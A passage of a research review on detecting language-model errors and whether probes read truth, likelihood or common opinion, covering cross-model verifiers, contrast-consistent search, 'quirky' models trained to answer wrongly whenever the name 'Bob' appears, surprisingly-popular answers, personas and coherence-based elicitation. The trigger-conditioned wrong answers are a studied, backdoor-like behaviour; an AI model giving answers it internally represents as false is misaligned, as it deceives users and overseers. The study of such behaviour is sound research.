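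Models can also repeat their errors about obscure facts. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that, on its questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. In 68.4% of the post-trained models' confident errors, which were concentrated on obscure topics, ten new samples repeated the same invented name or other entity. This fits Wagner and Abend's argument that training pushes a model to give its best guess every time, even if the guess is poor. But Tan's models were also instruction-tuned, and semantic entropy detected their inconsistent errors well, so instruction tuning doesn't always stop semantic entropy from working.

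A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. *HACK* (2025) examined false answers to questions that the models had the knowledge to answer correctly. The models gave between 9% and 43% of these false answers with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. A confident error therefore does not always mean that the model has learned a falsehood or lacks the relevant fact.

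Changing the prompt may expose some errors that repetition misses. Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that existing detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. They also found that over 50% of results were inconsistent across different prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a medical test. An answer that seems consistent under one prompt may therefore be less consistent under another. Changing the prompt would still not expose a misconception that the model gives every time.

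Low consistency isn't a reliable sign of a weaker model either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models apply medical concepts across related prompts. Among models with similar medical knowledge, the more consistent ones were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept didn't predict where the mistakes would occur. A hospital could therefore consider consistency when comparing models, but not use it to decide which of a model's answers to check.

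### Asking a second model

If a model's own signals can't expose an error, another model's might. Tan and colleagues give the first model's question and answer to a second model, called the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's activations. They then combine its score with that of a probe on the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, is chosen by testing different values on separate data. Adding a verifier raised the AUROC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87. When the probes were trained on TriviaQA instead, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

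Part of the gain probably comes from using a verifier with more knowledge. On Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, a probe on its own activations scored 0.825. A probe on the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with Qwen2.5-7B's probe. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best value of λ was 1, so Qwen2.5-7B's activations added nothing. The clearest evidence that a different model helps comes from Llama 3.2 3B. Its probe scored only 0.813 alone but 0.845 when combined with Qwen2.5-7B's, so it must have added information that Qwen2.5-7B's probe had missed.

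Two related methods need no labelled answers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare the text that several small models generate. When one model's samples agreed closely, the other models disagreed with it more if its answer was wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is under a second model, and treats very improbable answers as likely errors. Both methods depend on the other models not making the same mistake.

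### Common misconceptions or one model's quirks?

Tan and colleagues used a second model because repeated errors seemed to differ between models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This low overlap suggests that many repeated errors are quirks of one model. We would expect more overlap if most were popular misconceptions, because both models learned from large collections of human writing.

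But the figure covers one pair of models in one direction, and Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Qwen2.5-14B. Llama may have answered most of those questions correctly, leaving few errors that the two models could share. If, for example, it was consistently wrong on 16% of them and gave the same wrong answer as Qwen on 60% of those, the overlap would be 0.16 × 0.60 = 9.6%, even though the models usually agreed when both were wrong.

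*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models and finds that two models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, a result Zhang and colleagues cite. On one of its question sets, where each question has three wrong options, wrong answers chosen at random would agree only a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. A larger or better verifier may therefore answer more questions correctly but share a larger proportion of its remaining errors with the model it checks.

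The overlap in errors varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared four pairs on GPQA-Diamond, sampling each model five times. When at least one of the two answers being compared was wrong, both models gave the same wrong answer 46.5% of the time for one pair and 2.1% for another. *The Detectability Gap* (2026), which tested four models on trivia and other factual questions, likewise found that whether a question produced a confidently repeated error depended on the model.

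Shared errors aren't necessarily misconceptions either. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), a study of 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions, seven questions drew the same "wrong" answer from at least 36 models. For six of those questions, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

The evidence therefore favours a mixture of quirks and shared errors, with quirks probably making up much of it on the science and trivia questions that Tan's group used. The group mentions misconceptions in the training text and biases from later training as possible causes, but leaves the question open. Neither question set focuses on popular myths, where models could share many more errors. If two models have both learned that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, the second will give the first one's answer a high probability, so comparing them will make the myth look more credible.

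## Whether probes read truth or what text usually says

Probes usually did better than confidence scores in the tests of repeated errors, but this doesn't show that they detect what the model knows to be true. True sentences are also usually more probable as text than false ones, they may use different words, and more people accept them. A probe that detected one of these properties could score well on ordinary facts and still mark a popular misconception as true.

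### Truth and likelihood

Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it. The correlation was 0.85 for sentences that place a city in a country and 0.95 for sentences that translate a Spanish word. A probe that detected only likelihood would do well on both sets.

Adding "not" reverses the relationship. The correlations were −0.63 for the negated city statements and −0.89 for the negated translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false.

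As another control, Marks and Tegmark had a model generate 10,000 passages that stated no particular facts, and ended each with either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on these passages can learn only about likelihood. It was accurate on the Spanish translations, but worse than chance on sets where the true statements tended to be less likely than the false ones. Probes trained on true and false number comparisons classified more than 95% of the translations correctly in the two larger models, so they must have detected something other than the likelihood of the text.

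The steering results are less clear. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations for false translations and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards "TRUE", on a scale where 1 means the model accepted them as confidently as true statements. In LLaMA-2-70B, the direction from the city statements and their negations scored 0.81, and the direction from the likelihood passages scored 0.68. When they tried to make true translations look false, the scores were much further apart, at 0.95 and 0.27. They suggest that the likelihood direction works as well as it does because truth and likelihood almost coincide for plain translations. Repeating the test on negated translations would check this explanation.

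Models can also confuse plausibility with other properties, such as logical validity. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examined models' judgements of whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. Nearly all the Qwen and Gemma models tested had at least one layer where shifting activations along a plausibility direction strongly changed these judgements. Shifting activations along a validity direction likewise changed judgements of plausibility.

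### Likely strings and common claims

These controls address how likely a particular string is, not what text usually says. "The city of Paris is not in Spain" may be a rare sentence, but any text that puts Paris in France implies it. A probe could detect how closely the model associates Paris with the country named, and reverse the result when the sentence contains "not". It would pass the negation test without detecting truth. If the training text closely associates knuckle-cracking with arthritis, the same probe would mark the misconception that one causes the other as true.

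Marks and Tegmark found signs of such a process. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements for plain city statements was opposite to the one for negated statements, as it would be if the model represented only how closely the city and country are associated. The two directions became perpendicular in later layers and eventually aligned. One interpretation is that the model first computes the association and then something more abstract, which might be truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also found that a probe's direction can depend on whether statements are affirmative or negated, and warns that probes may learn any feature that correlates with the labels.

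Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't rule out common belief, the alternative that Levinstein and Herrmann raised.

### What the wording gives away

A probe might also succeed because the words of a statement reveal its label. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training classifiers on short sequences of words and letters from the statements, without a language model. Only a probe that scores higher than these classifiers suggests that the model has added something.

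For most of Marks and Tegmark's sets, the floor was close to 50%, the rate for guessing. But it was 99% for statements that one number is larger than another and 97% for statements that one is smaller. The numbers range from 51 to 99, so a statement beginning "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true. A high probe score within either set is therefore weak evidence that the probe reads truth.

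Transfer between sets is a better test, because verbal cues from one set may be useless in another. Garg compared the wording classifier with the published probes on four transfers:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording only | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
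| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Probes trained on numbers score 0.97 on translations, which is 94% of the way from the floor of 0.49 to a perfect score of 1. The high scores on negated translations are also evidence against the probes reading likelihood, since the true statements there tend to be less likely than the false ones.

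Transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" mostly fails. The wording classifier gets every statement wrong, because a large first number now makes the statement false. The 13B model's probe does almost as badly, and the 70B model's probe is barely better than guessing. Both successful transfers started from sets that included opposites. This fits Marks and Tegmark's explanation that opposites stop a probe from relying on a feature that goes with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other.

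Garg notes that a stronger text classifier could raise the floors, but one trained only on these words would still have no knowledge of Spanish or geography. A probe can beat it by using what the model has learned. But the model learned its Spanish and geography from text, so the comparison doesn't show whether the probe detects the facts or what people usually write about them. Evidence from logical combinations has the same limit. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" and, less well, by "or", but common opinions can be combined in the same way as facts.

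### Many features fit contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels, so it might seem less likely to pick up common opinion. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argue that it can pick up almost anything. (Sebastian Farquhar also worked on semantic entropy, with a different group.)

CCS looks for a probe that gives "Yes" and "No" probabilities that sum to one, with one of them close to zero. Suppose a probe ignores the facts and responds only to whether a question contains the letter "z". For questions that do, it sets p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0, and for the rest it does the reverse. On a question with a "z", the loss is:

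[1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0

The loss is also zero on every other question, which is the lowest possible loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the same construction works for any yes-or-no feature of the questions. They also prove, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any CCS probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. For example, if a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1 on one question, swapping the two numbers reverses its answer but leaves the loss the same.

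They then tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In the first experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS was meant to detect whether each review was positive, but its accuracy at this task fell to chance. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

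The next experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said she thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's tone. Farquhar's group admit that CCS may only have detected whether the answer repeated the word in Alice's opinion. In an instruction-tuned model, they got a similarly clear result only after stating her opinion several times.

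A subtler version, in which the task was to classify a text's topic, did not state Alice's opinion on that text. Its examples showed her giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for companies but classified other topics well. Two simpler methods that also use no labels, principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, remained accurate.

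The experiment on TruthfulQA had no planted feature. CCS and the simpler methods did poorly with an ordinary prompt, but better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. That instruction shouldn't have mattered if the methods were detecting knowledge. A probe trained with labels worked well throughout Farquhar's experiments, so the problem was how the methods chose a feature, not the activations.

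The best reply is that the proofs show only that bad probes exist, which Farquhar and colleagues accept. CCS can find only features that a simple probe can read from the activations, and few of those may behave as consistently as truth. Burns has suggested that researchers could list these candidates and work out which one is the model's knowledge. Farquhar's group answer that the list would be long, because a model predicts internet text better if it represents many superstitions and the beliefs of many political groups and cultures, all of which would be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

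### Models trained to answer wrongly

A more direct way to test the reply is to build models whose answers are wrong in a known way. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". When asked whether a city was in the northern hemisphere, models given a "Bob" prompt answered "yes" if the city was in the eastern hemisphere, which puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south. "Bob" prompts also led models to accept sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 21 + 24 = 55.

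They trained each of eight base models separately on 12 kinds of question, giving 96 quirky models. They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The probes could have learned to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give, which are the same in Alice's prompts but differ in Bob's.

Probes on the middle layers usually identified the correct answer, even though the model's output was wrong. Probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answers instead. Probes trained on Bob's prompts with Bob's labels also failed to predict the model's output on Alice's prompts. Mallen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models represent the correct answer whichever name is in the prompt.

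They report the results as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. A harder test trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. There the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, about three-quarters of the gap.

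CCS does fairly well here, which supports the reply to Farquhar. It recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test, and its probes rarely switched to Bob's answers. But it recovered only 15% when Mallen's group trained it on all the data, including Bob's prompts, which is how its designers meant it to be trained. The format of the questions also mattered. On Mistral 7B, the share it recovered in the harder test fell from 67% to about zero when the questions came in a mixture of styles, and rose back to 52% when every question ended with the same standard request. CCS can therefore find the truth if researchers know which examples are suitable and train it on those.

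Quirky models are a good test of whether a probe detects more than the answer the model is about to give, but a weaker guide to misconceptions. These models learned from ordinary text before light further training taught them Bob's errors, so a probe could still recover the correct answer. A model that learned a popular falsehood from its original training text may have no correct answer to recover. Bob's errors are also unique to him. Most text correctly places Sydney in the southern hemisphere, so a probe that detected what text usually says, rather than what is true, would also pass the test.

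### How a truth direction can arise

Ravfogel and colleagues show in more detail how such a probe could come about. Their small models read sequences such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome", in which the attributes of the two subjects are either both correct or both random. A truth direction can form in five steps:

1. The model memorises the attribute that usually follows each subject.
2. When it reads a subject, it adds the attribute it expects to its activations.
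3. When it reads the attribute in the text, it subtracts that one. If the two match, they cancel, and if they don't, both leave a trace.
4. A standard operation called normalisation rescales the activations to a fixed length. True statements leave less behind, so rescaling makes the rest of their activations relatively larger.
5. This also strengthens the model's prediction of the second attribute. The model therefore predicts it more confidently after a true statement than after a false one, which lowers its training loss.

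A simplified example shows why normalisation matters. Suppose an activation consists of a number for Paris, a number for Rome, and a constant 1. "France, Paris" gives (0, 0, 1), because the expected and stated attributes cancel. "France, Rome" gives (1, −1, 1), and "Italy, Paris" gives (−1, 1, 1). The activations for the two false statements average to the activation for the true one, so no linear probe can put both false statements on one side and the true one on the other. Normalisation divides each activation by its length, which is 1 for the true statement and √3 for the false ones. The third number is then 1 for the true statement and about 0.58 for the false ones, so a probe that reads it can separate them.

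When 99% of the sequences were true, a one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Small models trained on short English sentences also memorised the facts before the truth direction appeared. Ravfogel's group don't expect large models to use exactly this mechanism, and they found only partial parallels in Llama-3-8B. That model gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after false sentences than after true ones. Shifting its activations towards "true" made the correct answer more likely again.

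Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of training examples, because the model memorises whichever answer is most frequent. If seven texts in ten say that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, a model that works this way will memorise "arthritis". The probe will then classify the misconception as true, because it matches what the model memorised, and the correct statement as false, even though the same probe could be perfectly accurate on capital cities.

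But the experiment contained no popular falsehoods. Ravfogel's group drew the wrong attributes at random from 512 possibilities, so the most frequent answer was always the correct one. Their results show that agreement with the majority is enough to produce a truth direction, but they don't rule out that large models have something better. Real text also contains arguments, measurements and logical connections between facts, which could lead a model away from the most common answer.

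### Which test would decide the matter

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes on instruction-following models, concludes that researchers can establish what a probe measures only by testing it on cases where the possible targets, such as truth and common opinion, would give different answers. Adding more questions won't help if the targets give the same answer to all of them. To tell truth from common opinion, researchers need statements that are true, widely denied and known to the model.

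Existing evidence doesn't quite settle whether probes read truth or what text usually says. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate falsehoods that their historical characters would have believed from falsehoods they would have rejected. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the model appears to represent "people of that era believed this" separately from "this is true". But people today mostly reject those old errors, so these examples can't separate truth from current opinion. TruthfulQA contains current misconceptions, but a probe trained on its labels could learn to mark popular claims as false.

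A better test would train the probe on uncontroversial facts, such as the locations of cities, and then apply it to the disputed statements. Researchers would also need to count how often the training text asserts and denies each disputed statement. A myth can be popular in conversation even though most online writing about it corrects it, and a probe that tracked what text usually says would then correctly label the myth false.

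Researchers could check that the model knows the truth by adapting a procedure from von Klinski and colleagues. They sampled five answers to each question from the model in its ordinary assistant role, at temperature 1, and discarded the questions on which it disagreed with the facts. Without this step, a probe could fail just because the model had never learned the answer. But the model answers every remaining question correctly, so the probe might be detecting the answer the model is about to give rather than the truth.

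Mallen's method would deal with this. Researchers could train the model to repeat the popular view whenever "Bob" is in the prompt, without training the probe on any of Bob's prompts. They would then show the probe a true but widely denied statement with and without Bob's name:

| What the probe detects | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| What the model knows to be true | True | True |
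| The answer the model is about to give | True | False |
| What text usually says | False | False |

Each possibility predicts a different pair of results. Finding enough statements is difficult, because the more heavily the training text contradicts a truth, the less likely the model is to have learned it.

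## Whether truth can be recovered where most people are wrong

Even when most texts repeat a myth, a few usually contradict it. Counting answers would favour the myth, so researchers have proposed several methods that use other signs of truth to find the correct answer without an answer key.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

In 2004, Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a method for scoring surveys in which people answer a question and predict how others will answer it. Respondents score higher for an answer that is more common than people predicted. Prelec designed the method to reward honest answers, but *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) showed that comparing how common an answer is with how common people predicted it would be can also identify the correct answer.

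Suppose 65% of respondents answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average respondents predict that 75% will. The other 35% answer "no", which is more than the predicted 25%. This makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg.

The method works here because both groups predict a high "yes" vote. People who know only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city assume that nearly everyone will agree with them, and people who know about Harrisburg realize that many others don't. Prelec and colleagues model this with two possible worlds. In the world where Philadelphia is the capital, 90% of people vote "yes", and in the actual world, where it isn't, 60% do. Respondents know both rates but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%, above the actual vote.

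Votes and confidence alone can't do this, even if every respondent reasons perfectly. Prelec's group prove it by constructing two questions with identical votes and identical confidence but opposite answers:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
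| Average predicted "yes" vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

In tests on 490 yes-or-no questions put to people, choosing the surprisingly popular answer, the one more people gave than respondents had predicted, led to 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge.

The method assumes that an answer gets more votes when it is true than it would if it were false, and that respondents have some idea of both rates. In practice, this usually means a minority has good evidence and knows that most people lack it. But a minority can be larger than people expect without having any evidence. In the survey that Wagner and Abend cite, about 10% of American adults said the Earth is flat. If respondents had predicted 5%, "flat" would have been the surprisingly popular answer.

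Expertise also seems to matter. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020), students predicted the winners of 216 American football games. The surprisingly popular choice was right 51.4% of the time, and the majority choice 53.9%. Among students who did well on a football quiz, the surprisingly popular choice did better than the majority, at 60.2% compared with 59.0%. Both gaps amount to only a few games. In a similar test on 110 US elections, among people who merely described themselves as extremely knowledgeable, the method was right 71.8% of the time and the majority 77.3%.

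If nobody knows that Harrisburg is the capital, the method can't recover the right answer, because "no" would get no votes and so couldn't exceed its predicted share.

### Surprisingly likely answers

Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to text. The score for a response r to a question q is:

τ(r, q) = P(r | q) / P(r | "?")

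This is almost the same as the PMI score that Holtzman's group used to correct for wording, with a bare question mark as the neutral phrase. Goel gives the example of a question about which Dutch city houses the government. Amsterdam is a natural guess for almost any question about a Dutch city, so dividing each answer's probability by its general probability can rank The Hague, the correct answer, above Amsterdam.

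In the Philadelphia example, the vote and the predictions concern the same question. Goel's denominator stands in for the predictions but leaves the question out, so it measures how common an answer is in general, not how many people would be expected to give it to the question asked. A myth tied to one question, such as the broken-mirror superstition, therefore keeps its advantage, as it does under PMI.

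To follow the human method more closely, one could ask the model to estimate how many people would give each answer, then compare this with how often the model gives that answer itself. But both numbers would come from the same model, without a separate group of informed respondents whose votes could make the result differ from what the crowd expected.

Goel tested the score on TruthfulQA by having software choose among the reference answers, and counted any true answer as correct. These are the results for four models, with the ratio compared with raw likelihood and with likelihood adjusted for length:

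| Model | Raw likelihood | Adjusted for length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

The ratio did best for all four models, with the largest gain, 24 points, for LLaMA-2 7B. But adjusting for length alone produced 20 of those points. Guessing would score about 46%, because an average question has 3.47 true answers among 7.6. Raw likelihood did worse than guessing, and the ratio did only about 12 points better than guessing.

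Goel also noticed that accuracy on TruthfulQA could rise further when the selection rule favoured answers that were improbable after a question mark alone and gave little weight to the question. This suggests that rare wording is a clue to the true answer on this test, which would fit Namjoo's finding that the true answers tend to be longer and more hedged. Some of the ratio's success may therefore come from how TruthfulQA's answers are written.

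The results by category are mixed. For LLaMA-2 7B, accuracy rose from 33% to 73% on questions labelled "misconceptions", and from 4% to 74% on questions that invite confusion between two people. It fell from 75% to 8% on "misinformation", and from 86% to 29% on logical falsehoods, such as whether all real numbers are real numbers. In many of the categories where the ratio did worse, the reference answer is "I have no comment". That reply is about equally likely after any question, so dividing by its general probability removes its advantage. Goel suggests choosing it when no other answer passes a minimum score.

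On two tests of everyday reasoning, the ratio helped or made little difference. LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy rose from 82% to 83% on COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, and from 77% to 82% on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story. The ratio therefore doesn't simply reverse the model's usual choice. But it adds to frequency only a measure of how closely an answer goes with its question, so it wouldn't help recover a true answer that no text connects with the question.

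### Learning which sources are reliable

A model could also favour a true minority answer if it learned who tends to give it. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) calls this the persona hypothesis. Training text comes from many sources, such as newspapers, health agencies and conspiracy sites. Sources that are right about one subject are often right about others, and they may share a style. A model that predicts text well could learn to group these sources into a "truthful persona", infer from the prompt which group it is imitating, and answer accordingly.

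To see how this could defeat a majority, suppose that 30% of texts come from reliable sources, which all say that knuckle-cracking is harmless, and 70% come from unreliable ones, which all say that it causes arthritis. Suppose too that any other statement is true 90% of the time in a reliable text and 30% of the time in an unreliable one. After reading three true statements on other subjects, a model should give the following probability to the source being reliable:

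(0.3 × 0.9³) / (0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.92

It should then answer "harmless" with a probability of 92%, although most texts say the opposite.

Joshi and colleagues first looked for such a persona in Alpaca, a small model trained to follow instructions. They trained probes on its activations for TruthfulQA questions, taken before it began to answer, to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The best probe reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%, a little better than guessing. It may also have detected which questions were difficult or contained a false assumption.

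They then trained Alpaca on true answers to most of the questions and tested it on the other 164. Few of the facts it learned could help on the test. Knowing that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, doesn't help answer a question about climate. Truthful answers still rose from 39.0% to 74.4% according to an automated judge, and from 31.7% to 58.0% according to human judges. Training on false answers reduced the automated judge's figure to 9.8%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia didn't improve truthfulness, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

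The persona hypothesis would explain these results, but so would a habit of contradicting the question, since "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%, so the effect of false answers carried over to new questions more clearly than the effect of true ones.

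A more controlled experiment used arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues invented operators with two meanings each and picked one at random to be the "true" one. For example, if an operator's true meaning is addition and its false one is subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5 or 1. They trained a small model on equations, each marked with the name of the agent that produced it:

- Agents A and B mostly used the true meanings of all four operators.
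- Agent C mostly used the false meanings.
- Agents D to G appeared with only the first three operators. D mostly used the false meanings and G the true ones.

When the researchers tested the model on the fourth operator, it tended to give true results for G and false ones for D. In a second version, where A, B and C were each truthful about different operators, the model gave false results for G because the agent G most resembled was wrong about the fourth operator.

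The result for D is relevant to popular myths. Of the three agents that had used the fourth operator, only agent C mostly gave it the false meaning, but the model still extended that meaning to D. The labels "true" and "false" were arbitrary, so a model could equally extend a true answer that only a minority of its sources give. Probes could also recover both the true and the false result from the model's activations, whichever agent it was imitating, so the model had apparently computed both before selecting one.

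This explains how post-training might make a model more truthful by changing which group it imitates, without teaching it new facts. But the grouping doesn't show which group is right, because a network of conspiracy sites can also be consistent across subjects and have a recognisable style. The clue may be weak in ordinary text, too, since false events clustered only modestly in the news articles Ravfogel and colleagues examined.

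The persona would also repeat any myth that otherwise reliable sources accept. If doctors and newspapers wrongly said that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a model that imitates them would say so too. Joshi and colleagues say that, if their hypothesis is right, models couldn't generalise truthfully to contexts for which the training data contain no true statements.

### Labels that fit together

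Instead of looking for reliable sources, a researcher can look for a set of answers that support one another. Contrast-consistent search asks only that the two answers to a question get opposite probabilities, which many features other than truth satisfy. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a stronger requirement, that a pretrained model should be able to predict each label from all the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), works as follows:

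1. Software gives random true-or-false labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, shows the model the claims labelled so far, and takes the label that the model finds likelier.
3. If two labels contradict each other, such as "true" for two different answers to the same question, it changes them to the best-scoring consistent pair.
4. It keeps the new labels if they raise the overall score. If they lower it, it may still keep them, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on.
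5. It repeats this many times, and can return to earlier claims and correct their labels.

The score for a set of labels D is:

U(D) = α × Σ log P(label | claim, all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

If a model predicts each of four labels with probability 0.9, the sum of the natural logs is about −0.42, compared with −2.77 if it can only guess. Multiplying by α, which usually starts at 50, gives −21 and −139, while a contradiction lowers the score by only a point or two. Because predictability affects the score so much more than contradictions do, the software repairs contradictions in a separate step.

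Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and a similar pair about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Labelling the pro-honesty and pro-correct-code claims true and the other two false is coherent, but so is reversing every label. Consistency narrows the choice to a few sets of labels, and ICM selects the first set because the pretrained model has learned how people use the word "harmless". The same applies to "true", which the model has also learned from what people write.

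On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 70B, labels from ICM led to 90.9% accuracy on new claims, close to the 92.0% from answer-key labels and well above the 81.9% from GPT-4o labels. Contrast-consistent search reached 63.0%. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, starting ICM from eight wrong labels caused only a moderate drop in accuracy, because ICM corrected many of the early mistakes.

These results show that a model can sort popular myths from facts without anyone labelling them, but reference works have already corrected the myths in TruthfulQA. Llama may have seen the test during pretraining, which Wen's group couldn't check because Llama's training text isn't public. The model may also have sorted the answers by style, since such a labelling would be fairly predictable too. Matching the answer key doesn't rule this out, because a model trained on the key could also rely on style.

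ICM can still outperform human judgement. Wen and colleagues showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the annotators picked the man's post 60% of the time. ICM reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% from training on the correct labels. The model had presumably learned differences in writing that the annotators missed, since its training text contained plenty of relevant evidence.

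ICM failed when the desired concept was unfamiliar to the model. Wen's group defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM then did no better than guessing. A truth that conflicts with everything a model has learned could be just as hard to find.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes the condition more precise. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours under the pretrained model, and argues that methods such as ICM and debate optimise it, at least approximately. They succeed if the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. For facts, that has to be the process that makes answers correct, and a model that closely approximates what people write about knuckles can still be wrong about what happens inside them.

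### When another pattern is easier to find

A false view can be as coherent as a true one, and a model may find it more easily. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a set of claims contains a pattern more salient to the model than truth. In place of ICM, they used a related method that takes less compute, in which the model labels some examples and the labelled examples go into its next prompt. They also tested contrast-consistent search and several other probes.

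In one test, each mathematics problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The character's opinion probably had a larger effect because the model is more sensitive to who agrees with a claim than to its punctuation.

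Another test used political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were unrelated. When Canavan and colleagues asked which statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combined many probes, but these methods weren't reliable across the other tests.

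This fits Farquhar's warning about contrast-consistent search, that a political group's beliefs can be as consistent as a model's own knowledge. On controversial misconceptions, the truth may even be at a disadvantage, because true answers that are scattered between two sides may be less predictable as a set than either side's opinions.

On the mathematics problems, contrast-consistent search did as well or better when every solution in its training set was wrong. Each wrong solution still supplied one true statement, because it appeared once with "Yes, this is correct" and once with "No". The model could also recognise many of the mistakes, which it might not do with a myth learned from its training text.

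The scores also failed to show when a question had no factual answer. Canavan's group mixed the mathematics problems with claims about political values, for which they wanted scores near the middle. All the methods that don't use labels gave nearly as confident scores for the values as for the mathematics. Researchers who use one of these methods because nobody knows the answers therefore have little way to tell if the method has found something other than truth.

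### Claims that no source gets right

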